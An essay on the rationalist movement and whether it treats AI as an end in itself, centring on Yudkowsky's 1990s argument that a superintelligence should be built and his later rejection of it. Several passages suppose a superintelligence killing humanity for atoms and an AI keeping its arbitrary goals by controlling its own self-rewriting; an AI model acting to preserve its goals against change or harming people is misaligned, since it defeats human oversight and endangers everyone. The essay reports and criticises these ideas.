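# The neo-rationalist movement and AI as an end in itself

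## Who the rationalists are, and what treating AI as an end could mean

The rationalist movement is a social and intellectual community that formed in the 2000s around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, and two websites, the group blog Overcoming Bias and the forum LessWrong. Its members try to form more accurate beliefs and act on them more effectively, using probability theory and psychological research on error. Many also expect AI to become far more capable than any human, and think this could lead to human extinction.

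Critics have often suspected that the movement's interest in AI goes beyond anything AI might do for people. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing an old human obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". Others say that rationalists now treat AI as an end rather than a means. This charge is hard to apply to Yudkowsky because he has held nearly opposite positions. In the late 1990s he argued that creating a superhuman AI was the right goal, and he now argues that nobody should build one. Watkins notes this change but still counts him among the people who gave the AI industry its intellectual foundations. The charge may therefore be true of only some rationalists, or of one rationalist only when he was younger. It also has several meanings, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

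### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The movement's earliest roots are in a 1990s mailing list where the Extropians discussed life extension, nanotechnology and copying human minds into computers. The Extropians followed a philosophy that Max More had set out in *The Principles of Extropy*. They were optimistic about technology, and many expected that people would one day live indefinitely. Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both later wrote a good deal about advanced AI, also took part.

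Two terms from that setting recur throughout the movement's writing. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. The definition concerns only ability, so a system could meet it without being conscious or caring about anyone. The Singularity, in Yudkowsky's early usage, is the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Other futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, use the word more loosely for a general acceleration of technology, and Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* calls Yudkowsky's version "idiosyncratic".

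In 2000 Yudkowsky and a few supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that at first aimed to bring about superintelligence. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. The institute predates the movement in its present form. The blog that drew in a wider public, Overcoming Bias, started in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main authors. Over the next three years Yudkowsky wrote hundreds of posts there on probability, self-deception, evolution, physics, ethics and AI. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the neighbouring effective altruism movement, he founded LessWrong in early March 2009 with those posts as its first material. Readers know them as the Sequences because he arranged them by theme to be read in order. The magazine Asterisk traces the origin of rationalist writing to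 the comments section of Overcoming Bias, where readers argued with the posts and with one another.

Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published a long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which the hero applies scientific method to magic. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users said they had found the site through it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, an early contributor to LessWrong, started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2013 and took many readers with him. LessWrong declined, and its revival began with discussions in 2016 and 2017. According to LessWrong's own history of the movement, Oliver Habryka then formed a team and launched the current version of the site.

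The movement's offline centre is the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses and MIRI has its office. The Center for Applied Rationality, which began as an offshoot of MIRI, has taught workshops there since 2012. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, whose adherents use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Effective altruism took its name in 2011, and its causes include global health and farm animals as well as AI. Many people belong to only one of the two movements. Both have received technology money, and Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk have all donated to rationalist organisations or supported rationalist figures.

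The rationalist community has no membership list, and its members disagree about who belongs. Alexander once joked that a rationalist is someone who believes Yudkowsky to be the rightful caliph. His serious point was that shared history and friendships hold the group together more than any creed does. This matters for the charge about AI because people who are rationalists in this loose sense may want quite different things from AI, or nothing at all. They include a MIRI researcher, a reader of Alexander's posts on medicine, and an engineer at an AI company who goes to LessWrong meetups.

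### Three senses of "rationalism"

In its oldest sense, "rationalist" refers to early modern philosophers such as Descartes, Spinoza and Leibniz, who held that reason can discover substantial truths about the world without relying on the senses. The empiricists denied this. The LessWrong movement is much closer to the empiricists on this question, since its members hold that beliefs should change with the evidence. Yudkowsky does keep a trace of the older view, because he favors simpler hypotheses before any evidence has come in.

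A more recent school of philosophy has a better claim to the name "neo-rationalism". Its best-known members, Reza Negarestani and Ray Brassier, draw on Kant, Hegel and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. They understand reason as a rule-governed practice in which people give, demand and revise reasons. The school developed within continental philosophy, independently of LessWrong. Confusing the two would especially distort the question of AI as an end in itself, because Negarestani argues that intelligence is its own purpose, and a reader could easily attribute his argument to Yudkowsky.

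Outsiders sometimes call the LessWrong movement neo-rationalism, but members do not. The EA Forum's *Rationality community* gives the usual names as "rationality community", "rationalist community", "rationality movement" and "rationalist movement". The phrase "radical neo-rationalism" is not an established name for the movement. It has no recognised originator or settled meaning, so readers have to work out from the context whether the writer means Yudkowsky or Negarestani.

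### What the movement means by rationality

Yudkowsky's essay *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* defines two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is the practice of making one's beliefs more accurate. Instrumental rationality is the practice of achieving one's values. Yudkowsky sometimes calls this "winning", and adds that a person's values may include the welfare of other people, so winning need not leave anyone else worse off.

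Yudkowsky takes his standards for belief and action from mathematics. The standard for belief is probability theory. For example, it is wrong to rate "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz", because every accountant who plays jazz is a person who plays jazz. Under decision theory, his standard for action, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. He calls beliefs and decisions that meet these standards Bayesian, after Bayes' theorem, which describes how a belief should change when new evidence arrives.

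The standard illustration of Bayes' theorem is medical. Yudkowsky's introduction for beginners, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, won the theorem many admirers, and the blog post *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy* reproduces the introduction's opening puzzle. One per cent of women aged forty who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80 per cent of the women who have the disease and for 9.6 per cent of those who do not. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is it that she has cancer?

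Take 10,000 such women. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, about 950 test positive too. The woman belongs to a group of about 1,030, of whom 80 are ill, and 80 divided by 1,030 is 7.8 per cent. In symbols, with C for cancer and + for a positive result:

P(C | +) = P(+ | C) × P(C) / [P(+ | C) × P(C) + P(+ | not C) × P(not C)] = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095) ≈ 0.078

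The test should raise her estimate from 1 per cent to 7.8 per cent, but she should still think she is probably well. Only about 15 per cent of doctors get this right, according to *An Initiate of the Bayesian Conspiracy*. Rationalists try to reason the same way about questions for which nobody has such statistics, such as whether a superintelligence will appear this century. The arithmetic is no harder, but the inputs are guesses. Yudkowsky concedes that no one can do the full calculation for most real problems, and says this is why LessWrong is a whole site and not a single page of axioms.

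Decision theory applies in the same way whatever the agent's goals are, whether a doctor wants to cure cancer or an engineer wants to build a great machine just to have built it. The movement's idea of rationality therefore does not make AI an end or rule it out as one. Evidence of whether rationalists treat AI as an end has to come from what particular rationalists value. Yudkowsky's website presents him as two men, one who writes about human rationality and another who works on AI.

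### Ends, means and a mink coat

A final end is something a person values for its own sake, and a means is something a person values for what it brings about. The simplest way to tell them apart is to keep asking why the thing is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) begins with someone who thinks it good to help people in need, because that meets their needs, which in turn gives them pleasure. At some point the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing is a final end. Someone who wants AI because it will speed up drug research, and wants faster drug research because people will suffer less, values AI as a means. In its simplest form, the charge against rationalists is that they value AI for its own sake.

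In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1996) separates two contrasts that philosophers had run together when discussing things that are good "in themselves". One is between ends and means, and the other is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from some other source. A thing can therefore be an end without being intrinsically good, and her example is a mink coat. People who want mink coats will not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas protect better from the cold, so they do not want the coat merely as a means to warmth. Yet the coat is worth nothing apart from human bodies, cold weather and a society in which mink means something. Shelly Kagan makes a similar point about the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be worth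 keeping for its own sake, but only because of what Lincoln did with it.

A rationalist could value a superintelligence as an end even if he cared about it only because humanity had made it, just as a curator values a pen as an end because it was Lincoln's. So he can't show that he doesn't value it as an end by saying that he would see no value in a superintelligence alone in an empty universe.

Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that these examples are self-defeating. If the pen has final value, it has it because the pen was useful, and the pen was useful because freeing slaves was good. The pen's value would then come from the value of something else, which final value cannot do. Tucker concludes that the pen and the coat have sentimental value instead. His argument depends on a strict rule that if one value explains a second and the second explains a third, then the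 first explains the third. Korsgaard's sympathisers might reject the rule, but Tucker's case against the stock examples is strong.

The charge against the rationalists concerns what people value, not what deserves to be valued, so it does not depend on who wins this dispute. Langton (2007) illustrates the difference in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. Money is only a means, but the miser foolishly values it for its own sake. A child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, even though it may be worth nothing. Critics of the rationalists usually have something like the miser in mind. They think AI is a tool that some people have come to value for its own sake.

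### Five readings of the charge

The most literal accusation is that rationalists value AI for its own sake. On this view, the world is better for containing a superintelligence even if no one's life improves as a result, much as some people think the world is better for containing wilderness that nobody visits. The view is coherent, but people rarely state it explicitly, and a critic who attributes it to rationalists should be able to cite a text.

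AI can also be a provisional end, a goal that someone pursues because they expect it to reveal what is worth pursuing. A student who does not know what to do with her life may work hard to get into university to find out, though she cannot yet name the good she expects from it. Someone could want superintelligence for a similar reason, believing that human beings are confused about what matters and that a better mind would be less so. Yudkowsky's early case for the Singularity follows this reasoning. Such a person cannot yet state a goal beyond AI, so a critic may mistake AI for their final end. But they would give up the goal if they came to think that the machine would discover nothing about value.

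Some people believe that AI is the one means on which every other end depends. If a superintelligence could do better science than any laboratory and better strategy than any government, then whether anyone cures malaria, and whether elephants or democracies survive, might depend on what it does. In expected-utility reasoning, even a modest probability of such an outcome, multiplied by everything at stake, can outweigh most other causes. A person who accepts these premises will talk about AI constantly and give it a whole career, and may treat other good works as a distraction. None of this makes AI an end for them. Others fear that a badly made superintelligence would destroy everything else people care about, and they may spend decades working on AI while hoping that no one ever builds one. The time and money people devote to AI, which critics often cite, are therefore very weak evidence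 that they treat it as an end.

In moral philosophy, "an end in itself" has another meaning, which gives the accusation a fourth possible sense, though not necessarily a critical one. Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves, with a dignity above all price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he was asking how to treat such beings, not which things make the world better by existing. In current terms, rational beings are moral patients, meaning that their interests count morally in their own right. Kant's criterion was rational nature, not membership of the human species, so it does not exclude machines in advance, though whether any machine could meet it is disputed. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes this from valuing a thing for its own sake. People may treasure a memento for its own sake because it connects them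 to someone they love, but they don't keep it for its benefit, as they care for a child or a dog. A person who thinks that AI systems are moral patients thinks they can be cared for in the way a child or a dog can. That person may still not want more of them made, and may even oppose making them for fear that they would suffer.

Goal displacement, the last of the five, is the process by which an organisation's means become, in practice, its purpose. It requires no belief about AI. Miński (2017), in *Robert Michels jako prekursor socjologii organizacji*, reports that American scholars credit its discovery to Robert Michels, whose *Political Parties* described socialist parties that began as instruments of revolution and came to care chiefly for their own survival. Robert Merton later described the same process in officials who keep obeying rules long after the rules have stopped serving anyone.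 An institute that works on AI to protect people could go the same way, even if every employee sincerely said that AI was only a means. Its staff have careers in AI, its donors expect AI results, and its standing depends on AI remaining the most important subject in the world.

This accusation is hard to prove, since purposes also change for good reasons. The pragmatist philosopher John Dewey thought that an end in one setting is often a means in another, and that no fixed list of ends would survive a changing world. An institute that moves from building AI to warning against it may have changed course because it learned something. Displacement has occurred only if the original purpose no longer governs what the organisation does.

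### Two tests

To help tell these attitudes apart, we can ask whether the person would still want the AI if it benefited nobody, and whether they would accept another way to get the same benefits.

The "nobody" question is modeled on a thought experiment by the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who proposed judging a thing's value by imagining it "in absolute isolation". The question identifies people who want AI and nothing further, but it misses some others who value AI for its own sake. Korsgaard observed that people may value a luxurious instrument for its own sake only on condition that it is useful. An engineer can feel that way about AI. He would lose interest in a system that helped no one, but he would still insist on AI over other things that help.

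The question about other routes exposes him, just as the offer of a parka exposes the owner of the mink coat. But the test is fair only if the alternative offers all the same benefits. If the owner turns down the parka because it would not impress her neighbours, she wants the coat as a means to being admired, and a fair substitute would have to impress them too. Likewise, a scientist who would be sorry to see a rival method succeed may want the credit and value AI only as a means to it.

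Suppose a hospital director has spent ten years raising money for an AI that cures cancer. She would not want the AI if it helped no one, and if a cheap vaccine prevented the same cancers just as soon and just as safely, she would take the vaccine and close the project. For her the AI is a means. It remains a means even if she believes, rightly or wrongly, that there will never be a vaccine and only AI can do the job, because the test is what she would choose if the vaccine existed. Her chief programmer works on the same project and wants the same patients to live, but he might argue for keeping the AI running even if there were a vaccine, because he thinks nothing so beautiful has ever existed. He would then value the AI at least partly for its own sake.

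A medieval cathedral, by contrast, is more than a means by both tests. It sheltered worshippers, drew pilgrims and their money, and advertised the town. But the bishop who built it might well have wanted it to stand even if no pilgrim came and no worshipper benefited. He would probably have refused to replace it with a plain hall in which just as many people would pray just as well.

It does not quite follow that the cathedral is a final end. Langton describes a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage. He values it for what it stands for, not for its effects, as he would a tool, or for its own sake. The bishop may have valued his cathedral in this way, for the sake of God. The two tests can show that someone regards a thing as more than a tool, but they cannot distinguish love of the thing from love of what it represents. Those who compare the rationalists' attitude to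 AI with religion need to say which they mean. The phrase "end in itself" also conflates valuing a thing beyond its use with believing that the thing itself can be harmed. A bishop could value a cathedral beyond any use without supposing that a fire would harm the cathedral itself, as opposed to the people who loved it.

The five attitudes to AI give these answers:

| What AI is to the person or group | Still wanted if it benefited nobody? | Another route to the same benefits? |
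|---|---|---|
| Something valued for its own sake | Yes | Refused |
| A provisional end | Yes, as long as it might show what is worth wanting | Accepted, if the other route would show the same |
| The one means on which every other end depends | No | Accepted in principle, but the person believes that none exists |
| A moral patient | Depends on whether the AI itself counts as somebody | Irrelevant to how people should treat an AI that already exists |
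| A purpose by goal displacement | No in words, yes in conduct | Accepted in words, refused in conduct |

The word "nobody" is ambiguous when the thing being valued is a moral patient. If an AI can have a good life, then someone benefits even in a world where the AI is alone. We therefore need to ask the question twice, first without counting the AI as somebody and then counting it. A person whose answer changes cares about the AI's welfare. A person who wants the AI to exist even if existing doesn't benefit it either values it in the same way as the wilderness and the teddy bear in the earlier examples.

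Interviews are close to useless for detecting goal displacement. If the hospital director's project had become an institute with two hundred employees by the time the vaccine arrived, what it did next would be better evidence. If the institute closed, or turned to the cancers the vaccine misses, its purpose was still fighting cancer. If its managers said within the year that the AI was always meant for something else, and the budget went up, a critic would have grounds to say the goal had been displaced. For the rationalists, the corresponding evidence is what their organisations did when their own arguments about AI changed, as Yudkowsky's did, and whether money and people moved to the alternatives those arguments favoured.

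## The early argument that creating superintelligence is the right goal

Between 1996 and 2001, Yudkowsky argued that humanity should create a superintelligence even though nobody could say what it would do. He thought that people did not know what was worth wanting and that a far better mind would find out. He made this case in posts to the Extropians list and on web pages that he kept revising, and these writings come closer to treating AI as an end in itself than anything he has written since.

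### From a tissue to the meaning of life

In December 1996, in a thread titled "Singularity-worship", a member of the Extropians list who signed as Twirlip asked how Yudkowsky could be so sure of himself. Yudkowsky had been telling the list that "the Powers will be ethical". A Power is a mind far beyond the human in Vernor Vinge's fiction. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) granted that his claim must have sounded like faith, then set out the reasoning about goals behind it.

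Someone crosses a room to get a tissue because he wants to blow his nose, and he wants to blow his nose because it itches. If there is already a tissue within reach, he has no reason to cross the room, so questioning one's goals is useful. If he goes on questioning his goals, he will trace most of them back to something evolution built into him, or something he picked up in childhood and never examined. Evolution made the itch unpleasant, and Yudkowsky did not count that as a justification at all. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justified itself and depended on no other goal, which would be a true stopping point for the questioning. He compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused thing that some philosophers have posited to explain why anything exists.

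Yudkowsky required his final end to be the same for every mind, which an ordinary final end need not be. Twirlip thought meaning depended on who was asking, so to him the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed him. Yudkowsky replied that a self-justifying goal, like the First Cause, could not depend on an observer. Even if the Meaning turned out to be a private experience such as pleasure, whatever justified one person's pleasure would justify everyone else's.

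The comparison describes what a self-justifying goal would be like, but it gives no reason to think one exists. Chains of reasons may end in things that creatures happen to want. Yudkowsky could not say what the Meaning was either, so he adopted what he called the Interim Meaning, "Find the Meaning via Singularity". He thought a Power that questioned all its goals would follow the same logic and would therefore be ethical, unless its builders had given it fixed rules strong enough to get in the way. This was his objection to Laws of Robotics, the built-in commands that keep robots obedient in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning. If human lives had none, he wrote, then ethically speaking he did not care whether humans "get ground up for spare atoms". He added that he believed human lives did have meaning, and that this belief did not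 rest entirely on faith.

His confidence that a machine could succeed where philosophers had failed came from an essay he had already put on his website, *Staring into the Singularity*. It defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He told the list that with enough computing power, a mind could move up a level, so that everything it had been able to invent became obvious. It would then see all human knowledge in one flash, as we see a whole picture. He admitted that he had come up with this idea in about thirty seconds. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) already said that he had got large chunks of the essay wrong.

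### The argument as a bet

The full argument has four steps. First, either some goal is objectively justified or none is. Second, if none is, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility gives nobody a reason to do anything and can be ignored when deciding what to do. Third, if one is, human beings do not know what it is, but a superintelligence would find it. Fourth, the superintelligence would then act on it. The argument concludes that creating a superintelligence is the right thing to do, whatever the justified goal may be.

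Yudkowsky (1998) gives the second step in a parenthesis in *Singularity Analysis*. He thought it moderately probable that life was meaningless, and that a superintelligence that became certain of this would stop pursuing anything. But he did not worry about this possibility while its probability was below 100 per cent, because "it cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence because they lose little or nothing if there is no God. Yudkowsky makes a similar bet on the existence of moral truth.

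Invented numbers make it easier to see what the bet depends on. Suppose a world in which a superintelligence finds and pursues the justified goal is worth 100, and not building one is worth 0.

| | An objective goal exists | No objective goal exists |
|---|---|---|
| Build, on Yudkowsky's assumptions | +100 | 0 |
| Build, if extinction is bad in any case | +100 | −100 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an objective goal exists. On Yudkowsky's assumptions, building superintelligence has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, and not building it has a value of 0, so he should build it. At one chance in a million, the expected value of building is 0.0001, which is still greater than 0. He should therefore build it unless he is certain that there is no objective goal.

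Now suppose that if there is no objective goal, the machine kills everyone, and that this is bad even though no objective standard condemns it. If the probability of an objective goal is 1 per cent, the expected value of building the machine is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98. With these payoffs, building is the better choice only if an objective goal is more likely than not. More generally, if the gain is G and the loss is L, the probability has to exceed L / (G + L), so a loss ten times the size of the gain raises the threshold to about 91 per cent.

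The bet therefore depends on a single zero in the table. That zero assumes that being killed does not matter to a person unless the universe has some objective reason for him to live. Few people want to go on living only if such a reason exists. Yudkowsky could answer that a machine without goals would sit idle and harm nobody, as he expected in 1998. But then his argument would rely on a prediction about how machines behave, not on the claim that nothing matters without an objective reason to live.

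Building scores 100 in the left-hand column only if the superintelligence discovers the justified goal and then pursues it, which is uncertain. Suppose that an objective goal certainly exists and rules out killing people, but there is an even chance that the machine ignores it and kills everyone. The expected value of building is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so even someone certain that moral truth exists has no reason to build.

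### Why a superintelligence was supposed to obey

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* gave an argument for dismissing that gamble. It distinguished Interim goals, which a mind pursues on the hypothesis that something is worth pursuing, from External goals, which it knows to be justified. An AI would pursue Interim goals until it became intelligent enough to discover External ones. Yudkowsky was confident of this because he believed that "questions of morality are questions of truth" and that truths hold up better than falsehoods when a mind redesigns itself.

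An AI that rewrites itself many times may start with some goals that its programmers chose arbitrarily and others that it can justify. If an arbitrary goal is lost in one version, nothing will bring it back, whereas the AI can work out a lost justified goal again. Over enough rewrites, only the justified goals should remain. Yudkowsky put the chance at 85 per cent that justified goals were certain to prevail above some level of intelligence, at least for AIs that humans could design. He told people who looked forward to enjoying chocolate after the Singularity that this was wishful thinking. He rated it "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence might keep arbitrary goals that humans had programmed into it, and warned that this was dangerous and nobody should try it.

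The gap in this reasoning is that an AI that wants chocolate has a motive to make sure its next version wants chocolate too, since otherwise there will be less of it. A goal can therefore last without a justification if the mind that has it controls its own rewriting. The later rationalist view is close to the reverse of Yudkowsky's early one. Under the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

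Even in 1998 he no longer assumed that an ethical superintelligence would be good for people. He conceded that he had said the Powers would be ethical without having "the faintest idea" what the word meant, and that the ultimate good might require breaking humanity down for its atoms. He thought the outcome for humans depended on whether superintelligences needed atoms, valued humans, and would upgrade them by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, everyone would die. He found the arguments on both sides of all three questions excellent, and they changed every month. But he did not think he needed the answers, because he could use the Interim Meaning to decide what to do in any case.

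In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) put the case to a general audience. The FAQ opens with a question about humanity's place in the cosmos, and its answer is that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors". Yudkowsky argued that something smarter than people would surely evolve or be made within a few million years, so readers might as well accept that technology would do it within their lifetimes. Each generation of better minds would then make the next more quickly, and people alive at the time might see the ultimate ends of existence, whatever those were. A later part of the FAQ, which the LessWrong post *Real meaning of life has been found* quotes, takes the meaning of life to be an answer to why one should get up in the morning. There Yudkowsky said that an AI that started with no goals could reason its way to a goal worth having.

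Yudkowsky (1999) made the same case in *Re: purpose of AIs*, a short message from December 1999 to people who already knew it. He wrote that the purpose of AI was to create something substantially smarter than a human in every domain, including philosophy. No one would then need to decide whether the machine was intelligent, since it would be a better judge of that than any person. A second purpose was to end human history "before it gets ugly", by which he mainly meant a war fought with nanotechnology. He admitted that no one knew what would come next, but thought it was probably better than carrying on with human minds until they blew themselves up.

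### Death, suffering and nanotechnology

Yudkowsky also had a reason for wanting superintelligence that was separate from the Interim Meaning, which was his fear of war. Many Extropians expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, within a few decades, and Yudkowsky expected it to lead to a very short war across the whole planet. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) proposed building a superintelligence first. It would start as a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself, and to get better at doing so, until it could decide for itself what to do next. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target, with 2005 preferable, and called these dates deadlines, not forecasts. The plan called for open-source software, an AI industry to pay for the work, and a non-profit Singularity Institute. Many of its details became obsolete once the institute existed.

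The plan counts as failure any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so permanently prevents the Singularity. Yudkowsky thought most of his allies wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, so a war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure". Describing the deaths of billions this way suggests that he measured success primarily by whether the superintelligence got built.

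Yudkowsky states his motives most fully in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000). The surviving copy mixes two stages of his thought, because he revised it in April 2001, when he was already working on Friendly AI, a superintelligence designed to be reliably benevolent. He recalls a time when he was sure that a superintelligence would be kind and loving, and says the matter has since become more complicated. He adds that if there is no ultimate good, he would choose a future in which people flourish. In his original argument, he had set aside the possibility that there is no ultimate good, on the ground that nothing would then be worth choosing.

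He defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that "technologically creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable" and works to bring it about. This includes people who see the Singularity as a means to some greater end and people who are merely curious. He compares the word to "libertarian", which covers people who want liberty for everyone out of principle, out of self-interest or because an astrologer told them to. He does require Singularitarians to treat the Singularity as a natural event that technology brings about, and to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, even if they believe that fate is extermination. Neither requirement concerns motives, so calling oneself a Singularitarian is not evidence of treating AI as an end.

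Yudkowsky's own reasons in the *Principles* are mostly humanitarian. He hoped for a future he called Apotheosis, in which every human being would grow in mind and strength of personality without limit and without dying. He noted that 150,000 people die every day. He wrote that he was working to permanently end child abuse, poverty, torture, old age and every other evil, and that this aim had brought him to the subject. In the 1998 post he gave a different account, in which he read a paragraph by Vinge about the point where human understanding fails and knew at once how he would spend his life. Both accounts may be true, but his description of his motives shifted, as people's descriptions of their own motives do.

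He gave a survival argument as well as the humanitarian one. He argued that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could only choose which came first. He pointed out that an intelligence could at least have a conscience. Waiting, in his view, would not change the options, and people now living would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were still alive, and he did not want to lose them.

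The argument from the Interim Meaning could not justify this urgency by itself. If the aim is only to learn what is objectively worth doing, a century's delay does no harm as long as nobody destroys the chance in the meantime. The deaths that occur during the delay are a reason to hurry only if death is bad, and whether death is bad was supposed to be one of the things humans did not know. In practice, Yudkowsky was relying on the ordinary values that his argument had set aside.

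The same hurry partly explains why he opposed bans. He opposed banning or even regulating nanotechnology, although he expected it to cause a catastrophe. He argued that if Western countries gave it up, rogue states and terrorists would develop it instead, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon lead to one against AI. Transhumanists also disagreed about which technology would save the world and which would end it, so he thought they would all lose if they started suppressing one another's work. Nor did he trust his own judgement enough to say which research was safe to stop, and for all he knew AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. In *The Plan to Singularity* he told his allies to be ready to fight any regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He now calls for governments to halt the development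 of superintelligence.

### What Yudkowsky thinks he got wrong

In 2008 Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, where he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997". In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) warns that he is working from memory and finds his old writings too painful to reread. He remembered the main point correctly, since the 1998 text includes the step that drops the meaningless case.

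He says one mistake was to think of utility as a sort of stuff that outcomes contain. He had taken "life is meaningless" to mean that every outcome had a utility of zero. But the case would be just as irrelevant to a decision if every outcome had a utility of 100, because only differences in utility affect the choice. Utilities measure how much someone prefers one outcome to another and have no natural zero. So the case is irrelevant only for a person who doesn't care at all which outcome happens, and hardly anyone is like that.

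A deeper mistake was about the word "right". Yudkowsky had thought of "should" as a pure compelling force, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) identifies the flaw as an unexamined equation between what is right and a "universally compelling argument". If an argument drove every mind that understood it to cover the Earth in staples, that still wouldn't be what anyone means by "right". Torture might also be wrong even if a powerful mind could understand this perfectly and torture people anyway. The younger Yudkowsky had argued that anyone who predicted that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right. He had missed the possibility that the superintelligence would do it even though it was wrong.

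He also blames himself for building on things he did not understand. He had grouped morality with consciousness and the existence of the universe as problems too hard for human brains, and thought they might require new physics. Because he believed he had shown that the meaningless case could be ignored, he felt no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" carefully. He later came to think that a best guess is good enough to reason with, but that nobody should build a superintelligence on one.

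In 2000, Yudkowsky realised that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless, and this doubt eventually undid the argument. On his premises the preference carried no weight, but people who had it would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes. Until then he had been convinced that no one could have a justified objection to the Singularity. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and presumably wanted to live. So Yudkowsky began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could give an AI in case it found none of its own, which amounted to accepting the −100 in the table above.

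At first he regarded this as a small repair. He did not see until late 2002 what his 1997 design would have done if anyone had been able to build it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, compares this to building a gun, loading it and putting it to his own head. He had accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone, but had never really believed that the Singularity itself could go wrong, because he thought a superintelligence would be too smart for that. A comment in the LessWrong thread *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now*, apparently by Yudkowsky, attributes anything he wrote before about 2003 to "me as a kid".

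### Does the argument survive if morality is objective?

A reader who had held the same view in the 1990s replied to the 2008 posts with an objection that he found more persuasive than Yudkowsky's own. To program a search for objective morality, someone has to specify what counts as finding it. A chess program can search for checkmate because its programmer has defined checkmate. Designers who could define morality in the same way would already have made the moral decision they hoped to leave to the machine, and without such a definition the machine would return whatever happened to pass the test they did write. People can look for things they cannot define, but they bring to the search many preferences they have never put into words, and an AI that starts with no goals has no such preferences.

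A reply to *Real meaning of life has been found* makes the same objection to the FAQ. An AI with no goals would have no reason to carry out the calculation, and an AI with even one goal, such as finishing the calculation, would have no reason to exchange it for another just because it learns that the other exists. The post's author still believes the old argument and thinks Yudkowsky gave it up for irrational reasons.

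Another reader in 2008 gave a better defense of moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. The reader argued that human morality might have evolved towards something truly good without anyone understanding how, much as animals become fitter without a theory of fitness. If so, an AI that carried out humanity's present wishes could make humanity's present errors permanent. Yudkowsky replied that the reader was still looking for a mysterious essence of rightness, something that could be right when the whole human species was wrong. The reader answered that people don't need to understand what morality is to know that it exists.

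That is a fair worry about any plan to build human wishes into a machine, and Yudkowsky's reply does not resolve it. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a discussion of what might motivate an AI, sets aside the philosophical literature because philosophers disagree about whether moral realism is true and even about what it means. It notes that no evidence now available could settle the matter. Besides moral realism, the early argument needs the claims that a machine would discover the moral facts and that knowing them would be enough to make it obey them. People who know that lying is wrong still lie, so a moral realist can consistently reject the last claim.

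### What superintelligence was to the young Yudkowsky

He treated AI in the narrow sense as a means throughout. In the FAQ he lists direct changes to the brain and links between brains and computers as other ways of surpassing human intelligence, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he chose AI because it looked like the best candidate in the time available. He insisted on creating a mind greater than the human mind, but he would have accepted another way of doing it.

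The provisional end fits these texts best of the five attitudes a person can take to such a mind. "Find the Meaning via Singularity" is almost a definition of one. The *Principles* supports this reading with an idea Yudkowsky called the sovereignty of intelligence. He reasoned that a Neanderthal could not have followed his argument and that he himself would have got everything wrong five years earlier, so he had every reason to expect that present human beings were missing something just as large. He believed there was at least one argument that deep which he did not know, and called this belief "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian". He wanted the superintelligence for what it would understand. He also wrote that he refused to hope for human flourishing if it went against the ultimate good, which puts the good first and makes the machine a means of finding it.

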